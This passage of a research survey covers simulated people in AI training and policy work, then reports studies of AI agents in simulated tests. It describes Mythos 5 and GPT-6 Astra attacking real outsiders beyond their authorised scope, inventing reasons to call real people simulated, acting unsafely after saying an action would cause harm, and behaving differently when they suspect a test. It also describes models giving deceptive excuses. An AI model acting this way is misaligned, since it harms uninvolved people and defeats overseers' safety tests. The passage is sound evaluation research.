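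Nine of the ten figures for false or harmful content rose, but several of the increases are small. For Llama's sales pitches, the whole increase comes from one of three rounds of checking. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training. The paper's best-known figures also exaggerate the link between success and deception. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from two different versions of Llama. For the version with the 6.3% gain, false claims rose by 5.7%.

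The extra false claims also can't explain why people preferred the trained model. They amount to about 3 in every 1,000 pitches, while people's preference for its pitches was 6 percentage points above an even split. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the model must have become more persuasive mostly in other ways.

El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, for which they specified only facts such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive. Populist language and false sales claims rose by an average of 19.3% and 18.0% relative to their earlier rates, while campaign disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The rise in populist language was the most consistent result, occurring for both models, both methods and both audiences.

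Simulated customers can't buy the watch case and find out that it isn't silicone, but El and Zou suggest that real audiences, who know things the text doesn't tell them, might punish invented details and so discourage them. They also consider a future in which people let AI assistants shop for them. An agent trained to persuade simulated customers would then be selling to language models much like the ones it trained on. OpenAI's service rejected the election campaign material when El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on it, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material.

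### Agent Hospital

In Agent Hospital, which Li, Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, the simulated users are patients and the task agents are doctors. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes it as a closed environment in which language models also play the nurses. Agent Hospital's learning method, MedAgent-Zero, does not change the doctor agent's parameters.

*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) explains the method. A simulated resident falls ill and visits the hospital. The doctor agent, which can't see the resident's medical record, chooses examinations, makes a diagnosis and plans a treatment. It learns from its mistakes by writing general principles, which go into a store of experience once they pass a check. A separate library holds validated medical records. When the next patient arrives, the system finds similar records and relevant principles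 and adds them to the agent's prompt.

Here too, the doctor agent can pick up faults in the simulated patients, but it stores them as written principles. If every simulated patient with a heart attack reported chest pain, the agent might store the principle that a patient without chest pain isn't having a heart attack, which is wrong for some real patients. A human doctor could read this principle and delete it, whereas a habit learned through GRPO is spread over the model's parameters and has to be found by testing.

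Papers on later simulated hospitals report similar learning. In *OpenHospital* (2026), doctor agents' diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of cases, and they ordered fewer unnecessary examinations. Agreement between their treatment plans and the correct ones rose less, from 58.5% to 61.5%. The patients were simulated, and *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) warns that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity. To find out whether such training helps real patients, researchers could test the doctor agent on the same real cases before and after training, with symptoms in the patients' own words, and compare both sets of diagnoses with the confirmed ones.

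## Role-played groups that advise on or make decisions

A role-played group can be a sound basis for a decision if someone can check its answer without relying on the role play. If the answer is a claim about what real people think or would do, the group has to resemble those people. In a direct test from 2026, simulated citizens did not reproduce the opinions of a real panel in South Korea or the way those opinions changed. Even an accurate simulation would not always be enough, because people sometimes have a right to be asked.

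### A panel of role-played doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic panel built at Microsoft in which a single language model plays all five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth argues for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

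As in MetaGPT, the roles only divide the labour, so what matters is whether the panel gets the diagnosis right.

The researchers tested this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a published diagnosis. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because participants in a pilot study could tell from the answer "not available" that they were on the wrong track. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts small differences that would hardly change the treatment.

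The table compares the panel, running on OpenAI's model o3, with o3 alone and with 21 practising physicians.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' result is weak evidence about ordinary medical care. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the researchers barred them from search engines and other outside sources to keep them from looking up the published cases.

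The comparison with o3 alone is more informative, and it shows that the panel mainly saved money. Without a budget, the panel led by 3.3 percentage points, or about ten cases, which could be due to chance, though the lead of the combined panels could not. Weaker models gained more from the panel. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

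It is less clear that the role play caused the improvement. When tested alone, o3 received only a short prompt, while the panel's prompt included instructions to track hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and consider costs. A single agent with the same instructions but no roles might have done as well, and Nori and colleagues do not report that comparison.

A hospital can't look up the answer for a new patient, so it would have to rely on the panel's record with known cases. But none of the 304 patients in that record was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the panel would find a disease that wasn't there. A hospital could measure this by running the panel on past patients, including healthy ones, and comparing its diagnoses with the confirmed ones, whereas making the five doctors more lifelike would not help.

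### Simulated citizens in South Korea

No published answer exists for how a country's citizens would judge a policy after discussing it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, argue that a simulated discussion can represent a real public only if the agents' opinions are distributed as they are in the population and the agents influence one another through what they say.

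To test the first condition, the researchers gave 640 agents the profiles of imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each agent answered eight questions from national surveys, such as whether the government should put environmental protection before economic growth. Every question had two options. The average error is

gap = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)|

where *n* is the number of questions, *a*(*q*) is the percentage of agents who chose the first option on question *q*, and *h*(*q*) is the percentage of people who did. On housing, 98% of the agents wanted looser income limits for home loans, compared with 53% of people, an error of 45 points. Across the eight questions, the average error was 31 points with GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study.

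That is a very large error for questions that divide the public. The share of people who chose the first option ranged from 51% to 70%, so agents that tossed a coin would have been off by only about 9 points. The detailed life stories in the profiles didn't help. Agents given only a sex, age, education and region were off by 30 points on average, and a model with no profile was off by 41.

The agents were also too similar to one another, as the "average persona" problem would predict. With the original questionnaire, which offered more options, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people from the same group. The agents did not show which groups disagreed, either. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times and reversed it 51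 times, with 10 ties. None of the five other models matched the direction in a majority of the comparisons, and their average errors were between 23 and 31 points.

A policymaker might accept a poor starting point if the discussion itself were realistic. To test whether it was, Jang and colleagues put agents into groups of six, three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. Each agent reported its position privately before the debate and after every round.

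Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides during the debates, and by the third round almost every contribution responded to another agent's. The researchers then repeated the experiment with each agent able to read only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same average split as before, so most of the agents that seemed to have been persuaded would have changed their minds anyway.

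Hearing the other agents changed the final position of about one agent in every three groups, beyond the usual variation between runs, and mostly on the one question that divided the agents before the debate. A one-line reminder in the prompt of each agent's starting position had a much larger effect, and far fewer agents changed sides when it was included. If an official read that half of a simulated public had changed its mind, that result would therefore mainly reflect how the prompt was worded.

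### The same debate about two reactors

In 2017, a South Korean committee asked a panel of citizens whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It surveyed the panel at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session. Jang and colleagues compared this real deliberation with a simulated one.

They built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the initial survey. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

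| Stage | Real panel | Lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After monologues instead of discussion | – | 27.9% to 48.6% |
| After discussion, with agents told their respondent's first answer | – | 43.2% to 53.8% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but after discussion the agents of all six models favoured halting it. Only one model started close to the panel, at 51.4%, and it moved away during the discussion, finishing at 36.9%. Telling the agents their respondents' initial answers brought the final result closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents adopted those answers.

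Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When it was presented as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. This is a weakness in a simulation of public debate, where people are supposed to learn from one another.

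The simulation simplified the real session, which lasted three days and included experts, moderators and time for questions. The agents read a short text and spoke three times each, with the models' extended reasoning turned off. A richer simulation might do better. All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance of the real outcome does not explain the failure. More encouragingly, where groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models could usually tell which group was more in favour of the reactors, although they misjudged the level of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

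Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated citizens should not stand in for the public in policy decisions. They see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments, because the agents gave varied reasons for both sides and nearly doubled their number of reasons during a debate. This use needs its own test, which nobody has yet done. The surveys record only which option people chose, so they can't show whether the agents' arguments include the ones that matter to real people. For example, the agents might argue about energy prices and never mention something that worries people who live next to the reactors.

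### Evacuating a graduation ceremony

A simulated crowd can be easier to check, at least in part, than simulated public reactions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with the staff who prepare an American university for emergencies. The researchers began with 100 agents playing students who reacted online to a lockdown announcement. The staff were interested in how rumours spread but didn't trust the simulation, because they couldn't compare it with real students' private conversations. The staff and researchers then chose to simulate the annual graduation ceremony instead, where they could watch the real crowd.

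The next versions simulated an evacuation of the stadium. A language model chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages to others, and a program with fixed rules moved the agents through the crowd. The staff kept finding people the simulation had left out, such as wheelchair users and the volunteers who direct people to the exits. By April 2025, the simulation had 3,000 agents, and the staff used recordings of it to show volunteers where congestion was likely.

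A month later, the researchers watched the real ceremony. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to look for them. The simulated students had no families, so the researchers added families to the simulation, which raised the number of agents to almost 13,000.

After the staff had confirmed that the simulated crowd left the stadium much as the real one did, they used it to compare evacuation plans. The measure was the time until 80% of the agents had left. In a severe storm, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner reduced this time by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. Three proposals came out of this work, and the staff adopted two of them:

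- Volunteers now learn to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects only part of the stadium.
- The university has separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

The third proposal, the new exit, went to a formal feasibility review. The simulation supported recommendations, and the people in charge of the procedures decided what to do with them. The police take charge during a bomb threat or a shooting, which limited what the staff could change.

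The staff are more confident in the simulation's accuracy than the evidence warrants. The researchers added the families because of what they had seen at the ceremony, so the simulation was partly fitted to the event it later matched. Predicting the next year's ceremony would be a better test. A calm exit also provides little evidence of how people behave when they are afraid, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

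They also did not compare their agents with a conventional evacuation model. The north-west exit is close to where students and families get stuck, so it might save time in any model that includes the families and the layout of the stadium. The university could test this by replacing the language model with a simple rule, such as "find your family, then take the nearest exit". Taillandier and colleagues recommend this kind of check. If the exit still saved time, the case for it would not depend on how well language models imitate people.

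*WhatIf*, a later study by Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), let five emergency professionals from one university team control a simulation of 12,278 agents. While it ran, they could move volunteers and police, block exits and rewrite announcements. They could also select an agent and ask why it had gone a particular way.

The most useful discovery came when one of the professionals, watching a simulated shooting, noticed that agents who could not use stairs had to cross the entire field because only one exit had a ramp. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier planning exercises. They could confirm it from a map of the stadium, so the finding did not depend on whether the simulated crowd behaved realistically.

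Other results depended heavily on how people behave during a shooting, which the simulation reproduced poorly. The agents gathered in orderly groups. When the same professional questioned them, she found that they were trying to agree within their groups before moving, which people running from a gunman are unlikely to do. Another participant thought the agents' answers were too similar. The team's joint plan led to the fewest simulated deaths of any run in the study, but that count is only as reliable as the simulated behaviour that produced it. The university could act on the missing ramp at once, but it would need evidence beyond simulated deaths to choose between two plans for a shooting.

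### A referendum on fares and taxes

Simulated voters can also recommend a policy. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) held simulated referendums on public transport in Chicago and Houston. The options were 27 combinations of a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers. In Chicago, 77 agents each represented one part of the city and ranked their five favourite combinations. If no combination had a majority of first choices, the program eliminated the least popular one and passed its votes to the agents' next choices, repeating this until one had a majority.

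With GPT-4o playing the residents, a fare of $0.75, a driver fee of $0.50 and a sales tax of 1% won all ten rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that combination won four rounds, and the same combination with a 0.5% sales tax won the other six. When the researchers gave the agents statistics about their neighbourhoods, no combination won under both models. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a city that followed the referendum set a sales tax of 1% or 0.5%.

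Representing the different parts of the city also had little effect on the outcome. With GPT-4o, the 77 agents with local statistics chose one combination eight times and another twice. A generic "average" resident of Chicago produced the same two winners, also eight times and twice. The neighbourhood agents spread their votes more widely, however, so they would be more useful for studying disagreement.

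Yan and colleagues find it encouraging that GPT-4o's choice for Chicago was close to the best options in a conventional transport model, which calculates how each combination affects residents' travel and spending. This match is weak evidence about what residents want. The researchers themselves complain that such models often produce recommendations the public rejects, and the agents had seen the model's estimates of travel times and costs before they voted.

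The results for Houston show why a comparison with real residents is necessary. The conventional model recommended the highest sales tax, while GPT-4o's agents chose the lowest in every round. The agents' choice may reflect a real dislike of taxes in Houston or a bias in GPT-4o, and a survey of residents could help show which. Both language models date from 2024. Newer ones might agree with one another more often, but they could still be wrong about Houston.

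### Companies and governments that ask simulated people

Several organisations already use simulated people. The American pharmacy and health company CVS Health has more than 100,000 simulated customers, according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026). The start-up Simile built them from almost three million answers that more than 400,000 people agreed to give. Employees test products and messages on them, and a study that used to take four to six weeks now takes 15 to 30 minutes. HotNews.ro's *O companie AI inspirată de „The Sims” are o idee îndrăzneață* reports that in one study the simulated customers did not regard giving medicine to their pets as a chore.

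The simulation informs CVS's decisions, and Sri Narasimhan, a vice-president of the company, describes the process as led by people. He claims the results are 85% to 95% accurate compared with traditional studies. That figure comes from CVS, whose investment arm owns part of Simile. Even if the figure is right, it measures agreement with other research, not with what customers later did. A study by the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive has the same limitation. Its simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, but *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the researchers compared answers to hypothetical questions and did not look at purchases.

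*Before It Goes Public*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a more modest use of simulated people. The agency's tool, Echo, uses simulated citizens to help officials find problems in a message before they publish it. The agency gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that told people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man sat on a sofa, and the public took it as a message about gender roles. If a simulated citizen had pointed this out, an official could have looked at the poster and agreed. Echo alerts officials to problems much as WhatIf drew attention to the missing ramp, and a mistaken warning would waste only a few minutes of their time.

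Companies that sell simulated voters make bolder claims. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that Aaru, a New York start-up, boasts that its technology plays a part in selecting candidates for office. This is a vendor's claim, and it leaves unclear whether a party followed the results or only looked at them. Key also describes Prime Radiant, a British company that is developing simulated voters for a mayoral campaign. They would recommend, street by street, what campaigners should talk about at the door. A campaigner who followed a bad recommendation without asking residents what concerned them might never find out that it was wrong.

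The simulated opinions can also reach people who don't know they are simulated. In March 2026, the news site Axios cited a figure from Aaru on how many people trust their doctors and nurses, and did not at first disclose that the respondents were simulated. Readers may have used the figure to draw conclusions about other citizens.

Investors expect the practice to grow. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile's latest funding round valued the company at $2 billion. *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie* (Mediafax) reports that Simile has also partnered with the polling organisation Gallup to simulate the public's answers to policy questions. Simulated opinions on public policy will probably need stronger evidence than simulated opinions on pet medicine, because a wrong answer about policy can affect people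 who are not customers and cannot easily avoid the result.

### Consent and accountability

Even if a future simulation of the Shin-Kori panel gave exactly the right answer, 59.2% in favour, some people would still object to replacing the panel with it. *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*, in The Straits Times, argues that public opinion has value only as a summary of what actual people believe. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, add that people judge a policy partly by whether they feel consulted. Neither text develops a full argument about consent and accountability, so what follows is partly a reconstruction.

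The objection about consent is that correctly predicting someone's agreement is not the same as getting it. Even if you know your neighbour would lend you her car, you still have to ask before taking it. The people on whom CVS's simulated customers are based agreed to give answers about themselves. This does not mean they agree with whatever their simulated versions later say, or with a decision CVS bases on it.

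Members of a real panel can also say that the question is badly put, ask to hear another expert, or tell a newspaper that officials misreported the result. Simulated citizens can't do any of this on people's behalf, even if they predict the vote accurately.

The accountability objection concerns who answers for a bad decision. Simulated citizens lose nothing if the policy fails, and nobody can vote them out. Someone still made choices that affected the result, such as which language model to use. In the Chicago referendum, that choice could halve the sales tax. If a mayor then said that "the public" had chosen the lower tax, she would be hiding a decision she or her contractor had made.

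These objections also apply to ordinary opinion polls. The 1,000 people in a poll can't consent for everyone else, and nobody holds them responsible for the policy. Officials still use polls as evidence and remain accountable for what they decide, and they could use an accurate simulation the same way. The objections therefore rule out counting a simulation as a vote or a public consultation, but not using simulated people as a source of evidence.

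They also matter more for some decisions than for others. CVS can choose the wording of an advertisement without anyone's permission, and a customer who dislikes it can go to another pharmacy. People who live near a nuclear reactor can't easily move away, and a government that decides without hearing them takes away one of their few ways to influence the decision.

Defenders of simulated groups can reply that the simulation only helps people deliberate, and that people still decide. The university's emergency staff used their simulation this way, and Singapore's officials describe Echo in similar terms. Pereira and Xing also accept simulations as a quick early check on how the public might react to an idea. The defenders' reply is good as long as people examine the results and then consult those affected.

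Both conditions can fail without anyone intending it. Pereira and Xing expect that organisations with good simulations will be tempted to hold fewer interviews. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the attraction for a campaign as getting into voters' heads "without ever talking to a single voter". CVS's simulated studies are similarly useful because they take the place of weeks of work with real participants. An organisation that asks real people less often has less chance to notice that its simulation has become inaccurate.

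A simulation that only advises can also settle a question, by leading people to drop an option before others review it. One member of the university's emergency staff suggested a temporary gate behind the stage. In the simulation, the gate saved less time than the north-west exit, so the team dropped the idea. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody outside the team had a chance to question it, and the gate never reached the feasibility review. Simulated people can also be persuasive in meetings. The professionals who tried WhatIf expected stories about particular agents to convince their colleagues more than statistics would. Someone who hears that a simulated student ran towards the gunman to find a friend may remember it as a witness's account.

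An organisation can guard against this by using the simulation before a real consultation and recording what the simulation changed. For example, the university could list the gate among the options it rejected, give the simulated evacuation times as the reason, and name the official who made the choice. Students and families who know the stadium could then object if the model had left out something important, as it once left out families.

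## Whether agents can tell simulated people from real ones

Agents often reason about whether the people and services around them are real, but their conclusions are unreliable and don't always affect what they do. In one large simulated test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against a real software maintainer whom it described as simulated. When researchers recreated that case and added evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 usually said so if asked, but it carried on.

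### Two suspicions that bias tests differently

Simulation awareness is an agent's reasoning that the people, services or tool results around it are simulated. Evaluation awareness is its reasoning that somebody is testing it. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone taking a driving test on a public road knows that the examiner is testing them and that the pedestrians are real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, explain why two beliefs an agent may hold can bias a safety test in opposite directions. An agent that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than in real use, which makes the test overestimate the danger, while an agent that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave better, which makes the test underestimate it.

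Suppose the refund shop's agent would break the rules and pay out cash in 5% of conversations with real customers. In half of the test conversations, it notices that the customer is a language model, reasons that nobody can lose money, and pays out cash in 15% of them. The test then shows a rate of 10%, twice the true one. If the agent instead suspects in half of the conversations that it is being tested for rule-following, and pays out cash in only 1% of those, the test shows 3%. If the agent has both suspicions, the test could show almost any rate in between, including the true 5% by accident.

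The effect of evaluation awareness also depends on what the agent thinks the test is for. An agent that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to be careful, while one that suspects a test of its ability may try anything that could raise its score. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to reproduce parts of another incident from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In one run, an agent concluded that it was doing a constructed test of ability, which encouraged it to try solutions outside its instructions. OpenAI's own agents had also correctly recognised that they were working on a well-known public benchmark, but the company they broke into was real.

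### Awareness in a robot's kitchen and a simulated office

When agents misbehave in a simulated company, researchers have to ask whether the agents believed the company was real. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, already raised this question, because its models took harmful actions in a simulated company when threatened with replacement. One way to investigate is to sort the runs by what the agent said about its situation and compare how often it misbehaved in each group.

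*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models controlling robots behave differently when they seem to suspect a test. Six models received harmless-sounding instructions for household and laboratory tasks that something in the scene made dangerous. In one task, the robot has to mix two stock bottles, which turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the dangerous action in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two models whose full reasoning was visible also acted dangerously less often when they seemed to suspect a test. Alt warns that if this holds more generally, simulated tests will make robots look safer than they are.

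Some or all of the difference could come from the benchmark's design. Each model did every task in six versions. In four it answered in words or wrote out a plan, and in the other two it controlled the robot step by step. Across the models, suspicion of a test appeared in 19% of the answering and planning episodes and 6% of the robot-control episodes. DeepSeek was also much safer when answering or planning, with 2% unsafe episodes in chat and 80% in the robot simulator.

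Invented rates show how much this could matter. Suppose DeepSeek acted unsafely in 20% of its 440 episodes of the first kind and 70% of its 220 episodes of the second, and suspected a test in 30% of the first and 10% of the second. Suppose also that suspicion had no effect on its behavior. It would still have acted unsafely in 27% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 40% of the others. Comparing episodes within each version of a task would show how much of the real gap remains.

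Suspecting a test did not always make DeepSeek cautious, either. In one episode with the two bottles, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

Some models in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) often reasoned that they were in a test, but the paper reports that this did not suppress deception. It simulated a company in which agents assign work on behalf of four employees. From private messages, two of the agents learn that their employee refuses to work with a colleague, Bob, who has harassed her. The other agents keep asking for reasons, and the instructions forbid revealing the true one. An agent could decline to explain or give up the preferred task, but of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. An agent that has convinced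 itself that its excuse is honest may see no reason to hide it during a test.

Suspicion of a test went along with safer behaviour in one study, had no visible effect in another and encouraged misconduct in a third. Subtracting a fixed amount would therefore not correct the result, just as it would not for over-cooperative simulated customers.

### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well Mythos 5 and other models could solve cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer of a public software project who had nothing to do with the exercise. It called the people it was targeting "personas".

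iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site where many developers publish their code, was "genuinely real". The agent still treated developers on the site as part of the exercise. An agent can therefore recognize that a service is real but mistake its users for part of a test. Nothing in the test setting kept this agent from reaching real people, so its mistake affected somebody outside the test.

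The institute initially said, in August, that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, and called the evidence mixed, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. It also acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the incident, according to The Record.

### Changing what the agent remembers

To test how much the agent's view of the maintainer had affected its behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute changed the information available to Mythos 5 and watched whether it acted differently. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software around it regularly has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. By editing the summary, the researchers could give the agent a memory of having found something out.

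They took a summary from just before a key step against the maintainer and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which it had used for real people and services, with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another language model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so nothing the agent did could reach the internet.

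The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. About four pieces were enough for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, however, and it continued in every run even with all 16 pieces. Continuing here includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one.

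Sixteen pieces of information about who the maintainer was had no measurable effect on what Mythos 5 did, but when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This is still a disturbing result for such a plain instruction, although a user would normally put the instruction in the prompt and not in a summary.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued under conditions in which they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most slight for the rest.

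This kind of gap doesn't prove that an agent knew it was doing wrong while it acted, because a direct question draws attention to something the agent may not consider during a task. In the runs where models continued, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Whether or not the agent knew, asking it if an action would be harmful is a poor test of whether it would take that action.

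### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave reasons that did not support the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each model used them. Some examples are:

- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent. Many human developers keep such a file.
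- The maintainer's profile invited feedback and contributions, so somebody must have planted it as a lure. Such invitations are common too.
- The exercise must have a solution, and this seemed to be the only way to reach one, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This assumes what it is supposed to prove.
- Dates in 2026 showed that the environment was artificial. Mythos 5 had itself come into use in June 2026.

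Every model in the comparison gave some invalid justifications, but Mythos 5 gave the most. All of those that the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas carelessness should also produce some errors suggesting that the maintainer was real. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid justifications than Mythos 5, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

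In another experiment, Mythos 5 started from a summary with all 16 pieces of information, and the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. It called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

### One hundred scenarios and eight models

The experiments with edited summaries all started from one incident. To see how common the behaviour was, the institute built an evaluation with 100 scenarios. In each, an agent receives a cybersecurity exercise with a stated target, and earlier attempts to solve it have failed. The researchers recorded whether the agent attacked outsiders, such as the maintainers of public software, to reach its target through them. Another model, Opus 5, wrote the responses of the simulated computers and people.

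The table shows how often each model reached the last stage, an attempt to carry out such an attack. It also shows how often each model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the main kind of reason it gave when it stopped before that stage.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Called tool results fabricated | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
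| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 had the highest rate, and it rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated. It sometimes reasoned that a service such as GitHub was simulated, but like every model except Astra, it more often stated that the services were real. The high rate is therefore hard to attribute to the model recognizing the simulation.

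A low rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable but otherwise similar model might go further. Opus 4.8 filled its context window in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have reached the last stage more often with a larger one.

The improvement in the newer Anthropic models is the hardest to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

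Another simulation suggests that the low rates may not hold elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its models in a simulated version of a different Mythos 5 incident, one of its own. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, compared with the 1% and 0.3% the institute had measured for them. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Simulation awareness may therefore have raised their rate in Anthropic's test, while evaluation awareness lowered it in the institute's. The scenarios also differed, and that alone could explain the gap.

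### GPT-6 Astra and one added sentence

The institute had already studied Astra in an earlier round of this evaluation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran the model without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of what it did. In 29% of runs, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs.

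The standard instructions listed the parts of the network that the agent was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not among them. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to check whether Astra had misunderstood this limit. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to misconduct in early testing, Astra attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs without the added sentence and in 4 of 49 runs with it.

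The sentence contains no information about whether anything is real. Astra had as much reason as before to think its surroundings were simulated, yet its attack rate fell from 52% to 8%. So in most of these runs, believing that nobody could get hurt can't have been enough to make it attack. It seems to have treated anything its instructions did not explicitly exclude as allowed. In the remaining four runs it attacked despite an explicit rule, so a developer could not rely on the sentence alone.

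Astra also treated automatic replies as its own user's consent. In the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, it asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, and in some of them it had first correctly reasoned that the message was automated.

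Within a single run, Astra could also describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. Some of the flaws it reported in the simulation were genuine, but others were mistakes. For example, it called one string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the string did have 64.

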